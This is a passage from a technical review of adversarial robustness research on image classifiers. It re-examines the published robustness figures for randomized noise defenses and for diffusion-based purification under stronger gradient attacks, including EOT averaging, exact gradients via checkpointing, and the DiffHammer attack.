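where σ is the standard deviation of that layer's weights and α is a scale the layer learns during training. With ordinary training, every α on a CIFAR-10 network shrank below 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was zero. The defense therefore depends on adversarial training, and the noise has to be present when the training attack computes its images. With that setup, some of the early layers learned much larger scales, up to 0.77, while the last layers stayed near 0.001.

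The network then kept 45.94% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels, 6.8 points more than with adversarial training alone. The attack used seven PGD steps, with one random draw per step.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, repeated the comparison with 25 draws per step. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with 10 PGD steps and five restarts. For the default version, the results were:

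| Budget | Network | No attack | One draw per step | 25 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | No noise | 82.90% | 65.44% | no change |
| 2 levels | Learned noise | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4 levels | No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | no change |
| 4 levels | Learned noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under the better attack, the noisy network was 6 points less robust than the ordinary one at the larger budget, where the noise had seemed to add 10 points. All five versions of the defense tested on this network were less robust than the ordinary network at both budgets. The same happened with a transformer trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although that attack averaged only five draws.

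Popovic and colleagues kept the strongest of the five restarts. This may have given the noisy network five chances to misclassify an input because of random noise, which could explain part of the 6-point deficit. It can't explain the 16-point drop between the two attacks, because both used five restarts.

Parametric noise injection shows none of the warning signs listed in 2018, such as single-step attacks beating iterative ones, so the retest also shows that the absence of these signs doesn't prove that gradients are useful. Däubener and Fischer suggested that the randomness of the prediction itself might explain why this defense stays ahead of a noise-free network under longer attacks, but the retest points to noisy attack gradients instead.

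Popovic and colleagues compared two separately trained networks, which shows whether adding noise is worthwhile but not how robust the noisy network would be with its noise switched off. The deficit may have arisen because noise also weakened the attack used in training, so that the noisy network learned from easier adversarial examples. This would also explain its higher accuracy on clean images.

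### Adv-BNN and its re-evaluation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, made every weight random, with its own learned mean and standard deviation. The network draws new weights for every run and averages its output probabilities over 10 to 20 runs. The defense also uses adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found that the random weights added no robustness without adversarial training, which suggests that smoothing by itself does little here.

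With adversarial training, the gains looked large. At a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. On STL-10, a ten-class dataset of 96×96-pixel images, it kept 37.6%, compared with 27.4%. The attack drew one new set of weights at each PGD step, and Liu and colleagues argued that the noise would cancel over many steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed accuracy, and they took this as a sign that more computation wouldn't help the attacker.

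In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) tested this by averaging the gradient over several draws of the weights at each step. The attack ran for 150 steps on the published STL-10 network, and more steps made no difference. Each prediction was an average over 40 draws. Zimmermann also retuned ordinary adversarial training to get a stronger baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN against the averaged attack.

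| Network | No attack | Budget 0.035, one draw | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw | Budget 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | no change | 10.8% | no change |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained against the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

At the smaller budget, Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points. The better attack cut this lead by 7.3 points and the better baseline cut it by another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN slightly behind. At the larger budget, Adv-BNN's original lead was 14.1 points. The better attack cut it by 12.5 points and the better baseline by another 3.8, which also left Adv-BNN behind.

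However, the retuned baseline is less accurate on clean images. Zimmermann's version scored 53.9% without an attack, compared with 63.2% for Liu and colleagues' version, so part of its extra robustness came from giving up clean accuracy. If robustness fell linearly as clean accuracy rose between these two baselines, one with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9% would score about 28.5% at the smaller budget and 8.3% at the larger. Adv-BNN's corrected scores are close to these, at 30.3% and 8.6%, so most of its apparent advantage disappears in this comparison too.

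Training against the averaged attack raised robust accuracy from 8.6% to 13.4% at the larger budget but lowered clean accuracy from 59.9% to 53.2%. This fits the idea that noisy gradients had made the original training attack too weak. The new network beat the retuned baseline by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but Zimmermann thought this lead might come from the choice of training settings.

Zimmermann doesn't state how many draws the attack averaged, so it is unclear whether more draws would have lowered these figures further. Problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from repeating the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments. But the original claims for those datasets rest on the same single-draw attack that overstated robustness on STL-10.

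### Whether random weights make gradients vanish

A theoretical result seems to support networks with random weights as a defense. The 2020 paper *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* proves that, in a large-data limit, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the image is zero. In its experiments on handwritten digits and clothing images, the average gradient shrank as it included more draws of the weights. An EOT attack would then have a smaller gradient to follow as its estimate improved.

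A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), explains that this result applies only to attacks that use gradients and requires the exact distribution of weights implied by the training data. That distribution is usually too hard to compute, so practical networks approximate it.

A gradient of exactly zero at the original image doesn't rule out adversarial examples nearby. If the loss grows as δ² when a pixel changes by δ, the gradient is zero at δ = 0, but PGD from a random starting point will still increase the loss. In practice, Adv-BNN's random weights gave no protection without adversarial training, and a corrected attack removed nearly all the robustness claimed for another Bayesian network.

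### Later networks with learned noise

Learn2Perturb (2020) learns how much noise to add to each layer's features and combines this with adversarial training. Weight-covariance alignment (2021) also learns how the noise in different features should vary together. It aligns the noise with the final layer's weights so that the noise has a larger effect on the outputs.

Popovic and colleagues list both among the defenses whose evaluations relied on the 2018 warning signs. Parametric noise injection also shows none of those signs, so their absence is weak support for these defenses. A test with many draws of the noise and an attack on the mean network would be much more convincing.

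When averaging over more draws stops improving an attack, a stronger attack may still exist. Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked a network with learned noise and found that averaging draws at the current image barely helped, but an attack that also averaged over nearby images did much better, though it needed more computation.

These tests also used fairly few draws, at most 25 in the retest of parametric noise injection and at most 20 in the 2026 evaluation of the oscillator network. When gradients are very noisy, a step based on 25 draws can achieve less than half of what a step using the exact gradient would. Such tests can show that a defense's claimed robustness is too high, but they may still overestimate the robustness that remains.

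### Noise on the outputs

*Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) added Gaussian noise to the class probabilities that a service returns. The noise was mainly meant to stop attackers who estimate gradients from small differences between outputs. On 100 ImageNet images, noise with a variance of 0.0001 cut the success rate of one such attack, ZOO, from 69% to 3%. Two other attacks still succeeded on 73% and 58% of images at that variance, but on only 2% and 7% at a variance of 0.01.

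ZOO is so sensitive to noise because it changes a pixel by only 0.0001 in each direction, and dividing by such a small distance greatly magnifies the noise. Park and colleagues doubled the query limit and let the attacker average, but ZOO still failed with its usual optimizer. With a different optimizer, averaging worked on two smaller datasets even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

White-box attackers had less trouble. When Park and colleagues let a Carlini–Wagner attack average 10, 50 or 100 samples, it overcame the defense. This is unsurprising because the noise enters after the last layer, so the mean network is the undefended one. A white-box attacker can switch off the noise and compute exact gradients without averaging.

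Park and colleagues also proposed adding noise to the logits during training and removing it at prediction. With a standard deviation of 100, this gave the following CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | No attack | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with a margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.30% | 47.95% | 48.61% |
| Logit noise | 94.38% | 88.07% | 0.0% |
| Both | 88.92% | 82.03% | 42.09% |

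Very large logits are a simpler explanation for why the cross-entropy attack gets stuck than the local maximum they suspected. To stay correct despite such strong noise, the network has to learn to put the correct logit hundreds of points ahead of the others. With a lead of 200, the probability of a wrong class is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient also becomes zero. A margin loss keeps its gradient because it compares the logits directly.

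This network has no randomness at prediction, so EOT can't expose the problem, and neither can a cross-entropy attack on the mean network. An evaluator who switches off a defense's noise should therefore also attack the remaining network with a margin loss.

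## Re-evaluations of diffusion purification

A noise layer barely lengthens a network's computation, but diffusion purification runs a large network about a hundred times in a row before the image reaches the classifier. The attacker has to backpropagate through all of those runs, and the first evaluations approximated this gradient poorly. As attackers improved it, the defense's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 71% to between 40% and 50%. Stricter scoring lowers it much further.

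### How purification works

A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build the defense DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, the defense first shrinks the image x slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε:

$$u_{100} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon.$$

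It then takes 100 denoising steps, from $u_{100}$ down to $u_0$:

$$u_{i-1} = u_i + d_i(u_i) + \sigma_i\,\eta_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a change computed with the diffusion model, and $\sigma_i\eta_i$ is a small amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels $u_0$. One draw of this defense therefore consists of 101 noise vectors.

With the usual settings, α is about 0.9, and the noise in the first step has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels. That is about five times the largest change allowed by the standard budget of 8 levels, so the noise plausibly masks the perturbation. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular attacked image gets its correct label back. The noise also hides the content of the image, so the defender has to choose an amount that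 removes most perturbations and still lets the model recover the right object.

Classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds with purification, 190 times as long as without it. But Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 images at a budget of 8 levels, using AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, trained without extra data, scored 65.24%.

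### Three ways to save memory

To attack DiffPure, PGD needs the gradient of the loss L with respect to x. The chain rule gives it one denoising step at a time:

$$\nabla_{u_i} L = \left(I + d_i'(u_i)\right)^{\top} \nabla_{u_{i-1}} L.$$

The noise $\eta_i$ drops out because it is added to the image and doesn't depend on it. But computing $d_i'$ requires the activations of every layer of the diffusion model at step i. Standard software keeps the activations from every step until the backward pass, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes.

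Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It treats denoising as a continuous process and solves an equation backward in time from the purified image, reconstructing the earlier images and computing the gradient along the way. The reconstruction is approximate, so the method evaluates $d_i'$ at images that the defense never produced. For example, if each denoising step adds a tenth of the current value, it multiplies that value by 1.1. Going backward, the method subtracts a tenth of the value it has reached, which multiplies it by 0.9. One step forward and one back leave 99% of the original value, and a hundred steps forward and a hundred back leave 37%.

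Nie and colleagues tested their gradient on an artificial problem with a known answer and found that the error vanished as the steps became smaller. In that problem, however, $d_i$ is a linear function of the image, so its derivative is the same everywhere and the test couldn't reveal gradient errors caused by inaccurate reconstruction. When they used steps a tenth as long on the real defense, robust accuracy barely changed, so inaccurate reconstruction may not be the method's only problem.

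Lee and Kim instead shortened the chain of denoising steps. Their surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which makes ordinary backpropagation feasible. The attacker computes perturbations on the surrogate and then tests them on the full defense. Backpropagation gives the correct gradient for the surrogate, which only approximates the gradient of the full defense.

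Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The attacker runs the full defense but keeps only the images $u_{100}, \dots, u_0$ and the noise. During the backward pass, the software reruns one denoising step at a time, computes its derivative and discards the activations. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so even a thousand saved images need little memory. Checkpointing is slower, however, because every step runs twice. When Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on an energy-based defense, checkpointing doubled the running time, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory somewhere past 150 steps.

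### The published scores for DiffPure

These are the main results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 brightness levels. The larger classifier is a WideResNet-70-16 and the smaller one a WideResNet-28-10.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Images | Gradient | Steps × draws | Score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Smaller | 512 | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | Single draw | 70.64% |
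| Lee and Kim | Smaller | 512 | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | Single draw | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smaller | 256 | Exact | 10 × 128 | Single draw | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Smaller | 510 | Exact | 100 × 20 | Mean logits of 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 256 | Exact | 100 × 10 | Majority vote of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 256 | Exact | 100 × 10 | Worst of 10 | 17.19% |

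The rows don't show a steady decline, because the images, classifiers and scoring rules differ. The second, third and fourth rows are easier to compare if all are scored with one draw. Du and colleagues' figure then becomes 45.69%, and the three results lie between 45% and 49%. With 256 to 512 images, each result is uncertain by four to six points either way, so the three agree within that uncertainty. Their agreement is encouraging because the teams used different code and gradients.

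Du and colleagues' 42.75% comes from APGD. Their version of PGD with a fixed step size left 41.76%, a difference of five images.

The new figures reverse the original comparison with adversarial training. Under Lee and Kim's PGD attack, an adversarially trained network of the same size had 66.01% accuracy, about 19 points above DiffPure.

The pattern on ImageNet is similar, at a budget of 4 levels. For a WideResNet-50-2, Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39%. Du and colleagues measured 34% on 100 images, and Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% under a majority vote of eight and 12.11% under the worst-of-eight rule. For a ResNet-50, the published 40.93% fell to 22% in Du and colleagues' test. A score from 100 images is uncertain by eight or nine points, so these figures are rougher than those for CIFAR-10.

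### How much each change contributed

The clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which an evaluator changed one thing and kept the rest nearly the same.

| Change | Conditions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint to surrogate gradient | PGD with 20 draws, smaller classifier | 74.38% to 46.84% |
| AutoAttack to PGD | Surrogate gradient, smaller classifier | 63.60% to 46.84% |
| Surrogate to exact gradient | PGD with 20 draws, 50 scoring draws, smaller classifier | 50.59% to 41.76% |
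| Surrogate to exact gradient | AutoAttack, majority vote of 10, larger classifier | 43.75% to 39.45% |
| One scoring draw per step to ten | AutoAttack with exact gradient, larger classifier | 35.16% to 17.19% |

The way the gradient was computed made the largest difference. In Lee and Kim's comparison in the first row, changing only that part of PGD lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. This result supports all three teams that re-evaluated DiffPure, who blame poor gradients for much of its apparent robustness.

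The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left robust accuracy at 63.60%, only 7 points below the figure that Nie and colleagues had obtained using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The better gradient therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points under AutoAttack and 27.5 under PGD. AutoAttack's early stopping and its rules for shrinking the step size, which cause trouble with other stochastic defenses, are likely reasons for the difference. How much of the total fall in accuracy is attributed to the gradient depends on whether the evaluator changes the gradient or the attack first, so no single split is correct.

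Exact gradients improved on surrogate ones by 4 to 9 points in these tests. Kassis and colleagues call the 4.3-point difference unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, but it amounts to 11 images out of 256, which could easily be luck if the two attacks had different results on as many as 50. The 9-point difference may understate the true one. Du and colleagues apparently scored the surrogate attack on a shortened version of the defense, because accuracy on clean images was 87% there and 93% in their own test. The lower clean accuracy should have made the surrogate attack look stronger.

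Scoring accounts for another 18 points in the last row. The attack checks for success at every step, so even with one scoring draw, each image has up to 100 chances to be misclassified. This probably explains part of the gap between 35.16% and the results near 47% in the other single-draw tests. The difference in classifiers doesn't explain the gap, since Lee and Kim found the larger classifier slightly more robust, at 51.13%.

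Du and colleagues also reran the adjoint attack and scored its final images with 50 draws. Accuracy was 91.67%, compared with 93.33% on clean images. They list 100 images for this test, but the percentages fit 60, in which case the defense misclassified only one more image with the attack than without it. This suggests that much of the damage recorded in earlier adjoint attacks came from unlucky draws.

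### Why the original checks missed the problem

Nie and colleagues checked for signs that their attack was weak. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, left accuracy at 85.42%, and adversarial images computed against the classifier alone left it at 89.58%. They took the first result as direct evidence that the defense didn't rely on masked gradients. But random outputs hamper Square Attack too, and images computed without the purifier aren't optimized to survive its noise. Both attacks can therefore be weaker than an adjoint attack that is itself weak.

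Random denoising seems to matter less for robustness than an experiment by Nie and colleagues suggested. When they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, leaving only the initial noise random, robust accuracy dropped by about 31 points, from 70.64% to 39.86%. Lee and Kim made a similar comparison with surrogate gradients and found a smaller difference. At the usual noise level, random denoising scored 44.77% and deterministic denoising 37.15%, a gap of about 8 points. With twice as many noising steps, random denoising had no advantage, scoring 50.43% against 51.29%. Most of the original gap probably arose because the adjoint method worked better on the deterministic version.

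Lee and Kim found the same kind of error in SODEF, a defense that doesn't use diffusion. SODEF passes an image's features through a differential equation designed to settle at a stable point, and its exact gradient fits in memory. Accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.28% when it used exact ones. The underlying classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF, so the defense lowered accuracy, though the poor adjoint gradients had made it look useful.

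### Errors in exact gradients

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the rerun matches the original run. Kassis and colleagues found several errors in earlier code, including one caused by rounding. A widely used software library converts the starting time of the denoising process to a different number format, and checkpointing code that ignores this runs the diffusion model at slightly wrong times. The differences are tiny at each step, but they accumulate. On one CIFAR-10 image, the error in the gradient was as large as the correct gradient after 100 steps.

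Kassis and colleagues conclude that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one, but the measurement doesn't establish that. A gradient of the correct length that is off by 60 degrees also has an error of 100%, and it would still help the attacker. Robust accuracy is better evidence of the fault's effect on the attack. In an earlier evaluation with supposedly exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 62.11% with one scoring draw and 56.25% under a stricter rule, which counted the attack as successful if any of 20 purifications of the final image led to an error. With the corrected code, these figures fell to 48.05% and 30.86%. The two evaluations used different images, but drops of 14 and 25 points are too large for that to be the main reason.

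They found another mismatch in the code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for purification. The code ran the defense with short steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been twice as long. Smaller errors arose because graphics software sometimes used a different algorithm for the same calculation during the rerun. Using the same algorithm both times reduced these errors to exactly zero, which suggests comparing every recomputed image with the saved one before trusting the gradient.

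Accurate gradients also removed the advantage of a more elaborate attack. DiffAttack adds a loss at each denoising step to disrupt the intermediate images. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with exact gradients, and it left 39.45% accuracy under majority vote, identical to the ordinary attack. On one ImageNet classifier, DiffAttack left 42.21% and the ordinary attack 32.81%. The additional losses seem to have compensated for a poor gradient, and with an accurate one they can divert the attack from its goal.

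### Few draws explain little of the fall

Nie and colleagues chose 20 draws per step by increasing the number until robust accuracy stopped falling. Accuracy leveled off at 5 draws against ℓ∞ attacks and at 20 against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The number of draws made no visible difference against ℓ2 attacks.

This was a sensible test for sampling noise, but it couldn't detect the bias in the adjoint method's gradients. Lee and Kim later lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, also using 20 draws.

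Later tests with better gradients also suggest that 20 draws are nearly enough. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion-based purifier, reports that using more than 200 steps and 20 draws did not strengthen the attack. Kassis and colleagues used 128 draws but only 10 steps, and their 48.05% is close to the results of the 20-draw attacks. Using so few steps could have hidden some benefit from the extra draws.

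Kassis and colleagues also measured the noise directly, by computing the averaged gradient 20 times for one image and recording how far apart the results were. The spread shrank quickly up to about 64 draws and then seemed to level off, so they recommend at least 64 when accuracy matters. In theory, the spread keeps shrinking, with a 60% drop from 10 draws to 64 and a 29% drop from 64 to 128.

A further experiment compared attacks on the larger classifier with different numbers of draws:

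| Scoring draws | Attack draws | Any error counts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| 128 | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |

The last row changes both the attack and the scoring, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 128 attack draws. The vote became more robust even though the attacker's gradient became more precise, which suggests that many attacked images are misclassified on somewhat less than half of all draws.

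In the column that counts any error, each image had 12,800 chances to fail (128 purifications at each of 100 steps), and about 17% of images survived all of them. The error rate on these images during the attack must have been well below 0.1%. The attack evidently made almost no progress on them, so the remaining robustness isn't just due to lucky draws during scoring, though a better attack could still break these images.

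Attack time grows more slowly than the number of draws. On a single 40-gigabyte processor, Kassis and colleagues' code needed about 17 seconds per attack step for either 1 or 10 draws, and 53 seconds for 128. Purifying 128 copies in one batch was 41 times as fast as purifying them one by one. But attacking 256 images for 100 steps would still take 5 days with 10 draws and nearly 16 days with 128 if no attack stopped early, which is why evaluators still use a few hundred images.

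### Purifiers that look back at the input

Some purifiers use the input image as a guide during denoising. GDMP (guided diffusion model for purification) adds a term to each step that pulls the purified image toward the input, to preserve its content. The input then affects the result through both the noisy image at the start and the guide at every step, and an exact attack has to include both effects in its gradient. The guidance term is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't track by default.

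Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two measures of similarity as the guide:

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass, gave nearly the same result for all three. The better attack showed that guidance improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. This makes sense because preserving more of the input also preserves more of the perturbation.

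Kassis and colleagues included the guidance path and lowered accuracy with mean squared error to 19.53%. Based on a measurement on one image, they describe gradients without that path as essentially meaningless. Lee and Kim's result contradicts this for GDMP. Kassis and colleagues say no earlier attack had included guidance gradients, yet Lee and Kim's attack lowered accuracy to 24%, so adding the path lowered it by a few more points.

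MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attack that omits the guidance path has no gradient to follow. Its designers reported robust accuracy of 92.67% with the smaller classifier and 92.26% with the larger. Kassis and colleagues attacked it through the guidance path, using 128 draws per attack step and 128 for scoring. When any error counted as a failure, accuracy fell to 2.73% and 4.30%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring rule, because even clean images may fail at least once in so many purifications. Majority voting, a fairer comparison, gave 25.78% and 27.73%. The defense is therefore less robust than DiffPure, which it had seemed to beat by more than 20 points.

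### The energy-based defense

Each of the 1,500 steps in Hill and colleagues' defense moves the image toward lower energy, as computed by a network U, and adds noise:

$$u' = u - c\,\nabla U(u) + \text{noise}.$$

Its published robust accuracy was 54.9% under BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues used checkpointing to attack a version of this defense, with 20 draws per attack step and 50 for scoring, and reduced its robust accuracy to 6.08%. Accuracy without an attack was 85.69%.

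Du and colleagues had to train a new energy network to do this. The derivative of one step is $I - c\,\nabla^2 U(u)$, which involves the second derivatives of U. The original network uses leaky ReLU units, so U is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of every step is then the identity, and the exact attack computes the same gradient as BPDA. The image's path still changes direction, but in jumps that ordinary gradients don't capture, much like the random threshold. Du and colleagues replaced the units with a smooth approximation so that the second derivatives would be informative.

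The 6.08% was therefore measured on a different network from the original, which still scored 53.5% under BPDA when Du and colleagues retested it. But the smooth version scored 49.80% under the same BPDA attack, so the two networks looked almost equally robust until the better attack reduced the smooth one to 6.08%. The original is probably also weak. Running adversarial images computed on the smooth network through the original defense would test this directly.

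### Changing the perturbation limit

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that gives up the usual limit on each pixel. Most attacks change neighboring pixels independently, and purification noise easily covers such fine-grained changes. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Every pixel has its own weights, and the attack optimizes them together with direct changes to the image. Instead of a limit of 8 brightness levels, it uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people:

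$$L_{\text{attack}} + c\,\max(\mathrm{LPIPS} - 0.05,\; 0).$$

The second term is zero as long as the images look similar enough, and it penalizes the attack when they don't. The attack averages gradients over 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10.

Under a majority vote of 128, DiffPure's accuracy was 3.13% with the larger classifier, compared with 47.72% under the ℓ∞ attack. On ImageNet, with a vote of eight, its accuracy was 0% with all three classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure had 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

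These results show that voting over many purifications doesn't protect against every change that looks small. They don't lower the ℓ∞ score, because the attack may alter individual pixels by more than 8 levels. They also can't be used to rank defenses, since the score of every defense Kassis and colleagues tested fell to almost zero. The comparison with the ℓ∞ attack is fair only if an LPIPS distance of 0.05 is as hard to notice as a change of 8 levels. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work and did not run a new study with human viewers.

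### Stronger purifiers

Lee and Kim used their findings to build a stronger purifier. It purifies the image eight times in a row, with little noise in the first six rounds and more in the last two, and averages ten such runs. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, 9 points higher than DiffPure's. On the larger classifier, its lead was 5.75 points.

This lead is less certain than it looks, because the attacks used surrogate gradients. The full defense takes 470 denoising steps, compared with DiffPure's 100, so a short chain probably approximates it less well. Exact gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by up to 9 points more than the surrogate attack did, and the difference could be larger for the longer defense. Checkpointing makes it possible to test this with exact gradients, though each gradient would take nearly five times as much computation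 as it does for DiffPure.

Purification also doesn't seem to make adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Nie and colleagues had found that adding DiffPure in front of one helped, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used better gradients. One such classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a purifier. The diffusion model gives the attacker a second network to exploit, and the purified images may differ from those the classifier learned to resist.

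## Whether averaging gradients over purifications misleads the attacker

The attacks that lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy computed better gradients for each purification, then averaged over all the purifications they sampled. Wang and colleagues argue that this averaging weakens the attack. Their own attack, DiffHammer, aims at only some of the purifications. They reason as follows:

1. One perturbation can fool some purifications of an image but not others. The vulnerable group is the largest set that any single perturbation can fool.
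2. The remaining purifications would need different perturbations, so their gradients conflict with those of the vulnerable group.
3. An average over both groups can therefore point in a useless direction, which Wang and colleagues call a gradient dilemma.
4. The attacker should identify the vulnerable group and follow its gradients alone.

There is good evidence that purifications of the same image differ. After an attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels, 46.3% of CIFAR-10 images behind DiffPure got the right label on some of ten purifications and a wrong one on others. But these mixed results don't prove that the gradients conflict, since a larger step in the same direction might fool the remaining purifications too.

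Wang and colleagues suspect the conflict comes from classes with several distinct clusters. Turning a cat into one breed of dog may be easier than turning it into every breed at once, and different purifications may move the image toward different breeds. They showed this effect in a two-dimensional simulation but say the causes in real images are not fully understood.

### Two purifications whose gradients cancel

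Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by δ, and two equally likely purifications have losses of $1-(\delta-1)^2$ and $1-(\delta+1)^2$. At δ = 0 their gradients, 2 and −2, cancel. The average loss is $-\delta^2$, so EOT returns to 0 from any starting point. If a purification fails when its loss exceeds 0.5, neither fails at δ = 0. An attacker who follows only the first purification's gradient reaches δ = 1, where that purification fails, so half of all queries fail.

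In this example, the attack gets stuck where the gradients cancel because both losses curve downward. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier curves upward, so the average loss would be lowest where the gradients cancel, and an attack from a random start would move away from that point.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that EOT is less effective than attacking one group if the losses of the two groups curve downward strongly enough and peak far enough apart. However, the proof compares EOT's total loss over both groups with the targeted attack's loss on its own group, and leaves out how badly the targeted attack does on the other. If the error probability in the example rises gradually with the loss, as $1/(1+e^{-\text{loss}})$, the example meets the theorem's conditions, but EOT causes errors on 50% of queries and the targeted attack on only 39%. Whether averaging hurts therefore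 depends on how sharply each purification switches from right to wrong as the loss rises.

### How DiffHammer selects purifications

At each step, DiffHammer purifies the image ten times. For each purified image it computes the loss $L_i$ and the gradient $g_i$ with respect to that purified image. This is cheap because it involves only the classifier. The attack then searches for one change Δ that would fool as many purifications as possible if the losses were linear:

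$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_i \sigma(L_i + \Delta \cdot g_i), \qquad w_i = \sigma(L_i + \Delta^{*} \cdot g_i).$$

σ converts a loss into a probability of error, and Δ* is the best change found. The weight $w_i$ is near 1 if Δ* would probably cause an error on that purification, and near 0 if it probably wouldn't. The attack follows the weighted sum of the gradients, blended with the gradient from earlier steps. By step 25, the new gradient makes up only a fifth of the blend. Alternating between estimating group membership and improving the solution is a standard statistical method called expectation maximization.

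The attack still needs a gradient with respect to the original image. If $J_i$ is the derivative of purification i, the exact weighted gradient is $\sum_i w_i J_i^\top g_i$, which requires ten expensive backward passes through the diffusion model. Gradient grafting needs only one:

$$\sum_i w_i J_i^\top g_i \approx \hat J^\top \sum_i w_i g_i.$$

To choose which purification supplies $\hat J$, the attack estimates which one's signed gradient would do the most damage across all ten. Using all ten derivatives lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points but took about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's derivative raised accuracy by 27.4 points. Grafting works well only if the purifications have similar derivatives, so any conflict between their gradients would have to come mainly from the classifier.

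### Results within 10 to 30 steps

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8 levels and up to 150 steps over three restarts. They compared it with PGD and with DMI, an attack that randomly transforms its input to make perturbations transfer better between networks.

| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst of ten | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst of ten |
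|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DMI | 45.64% | 25.20% | 43.40% | 32.42% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

DiffHammer reached 90% of the best attack's effect in 13 to 20 steps on these two defenses, while DMI took 27 to 41. PGD reached that level only for the worst-of-ten score on DiffPure, after 112 steps. On the easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 38.36%, compared with 54.30% for PGD.

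These results show that DiffHammer is fast, but they don't show that selecting purifications is the reason. DMI doesn't select purifications, yet its improvement over PGD in average accuracy was about 70% of DiffHammer's on DiffPure and 77% on GDMP. The ablations changed the gradient, the blending and the number of draws, but none tested selection directly by weighting every purification equally and keeping the rest of the attack the same.

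Selection also made little difference on adversarially trained classifiers. With one such classifier behind DiffPure, average accuracy was 53.65% under DiffHammer and 53.30% under PGD. Wang and colleagues think adversarial training reduces the conflict between gradients.

Wang and colleagues also adapted two variance-reduction attacks to average over purifications. On DiffPure, these attacks left average accuracy at 50.55% and 59.12%, both higher than under DMI. They attribute the poor results to the attempt to fool every purification, but the attacks estimated their corrections from gradients that took less compute because they skipped the purifier, which may also explain the results.

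### The reply from DiffBreak

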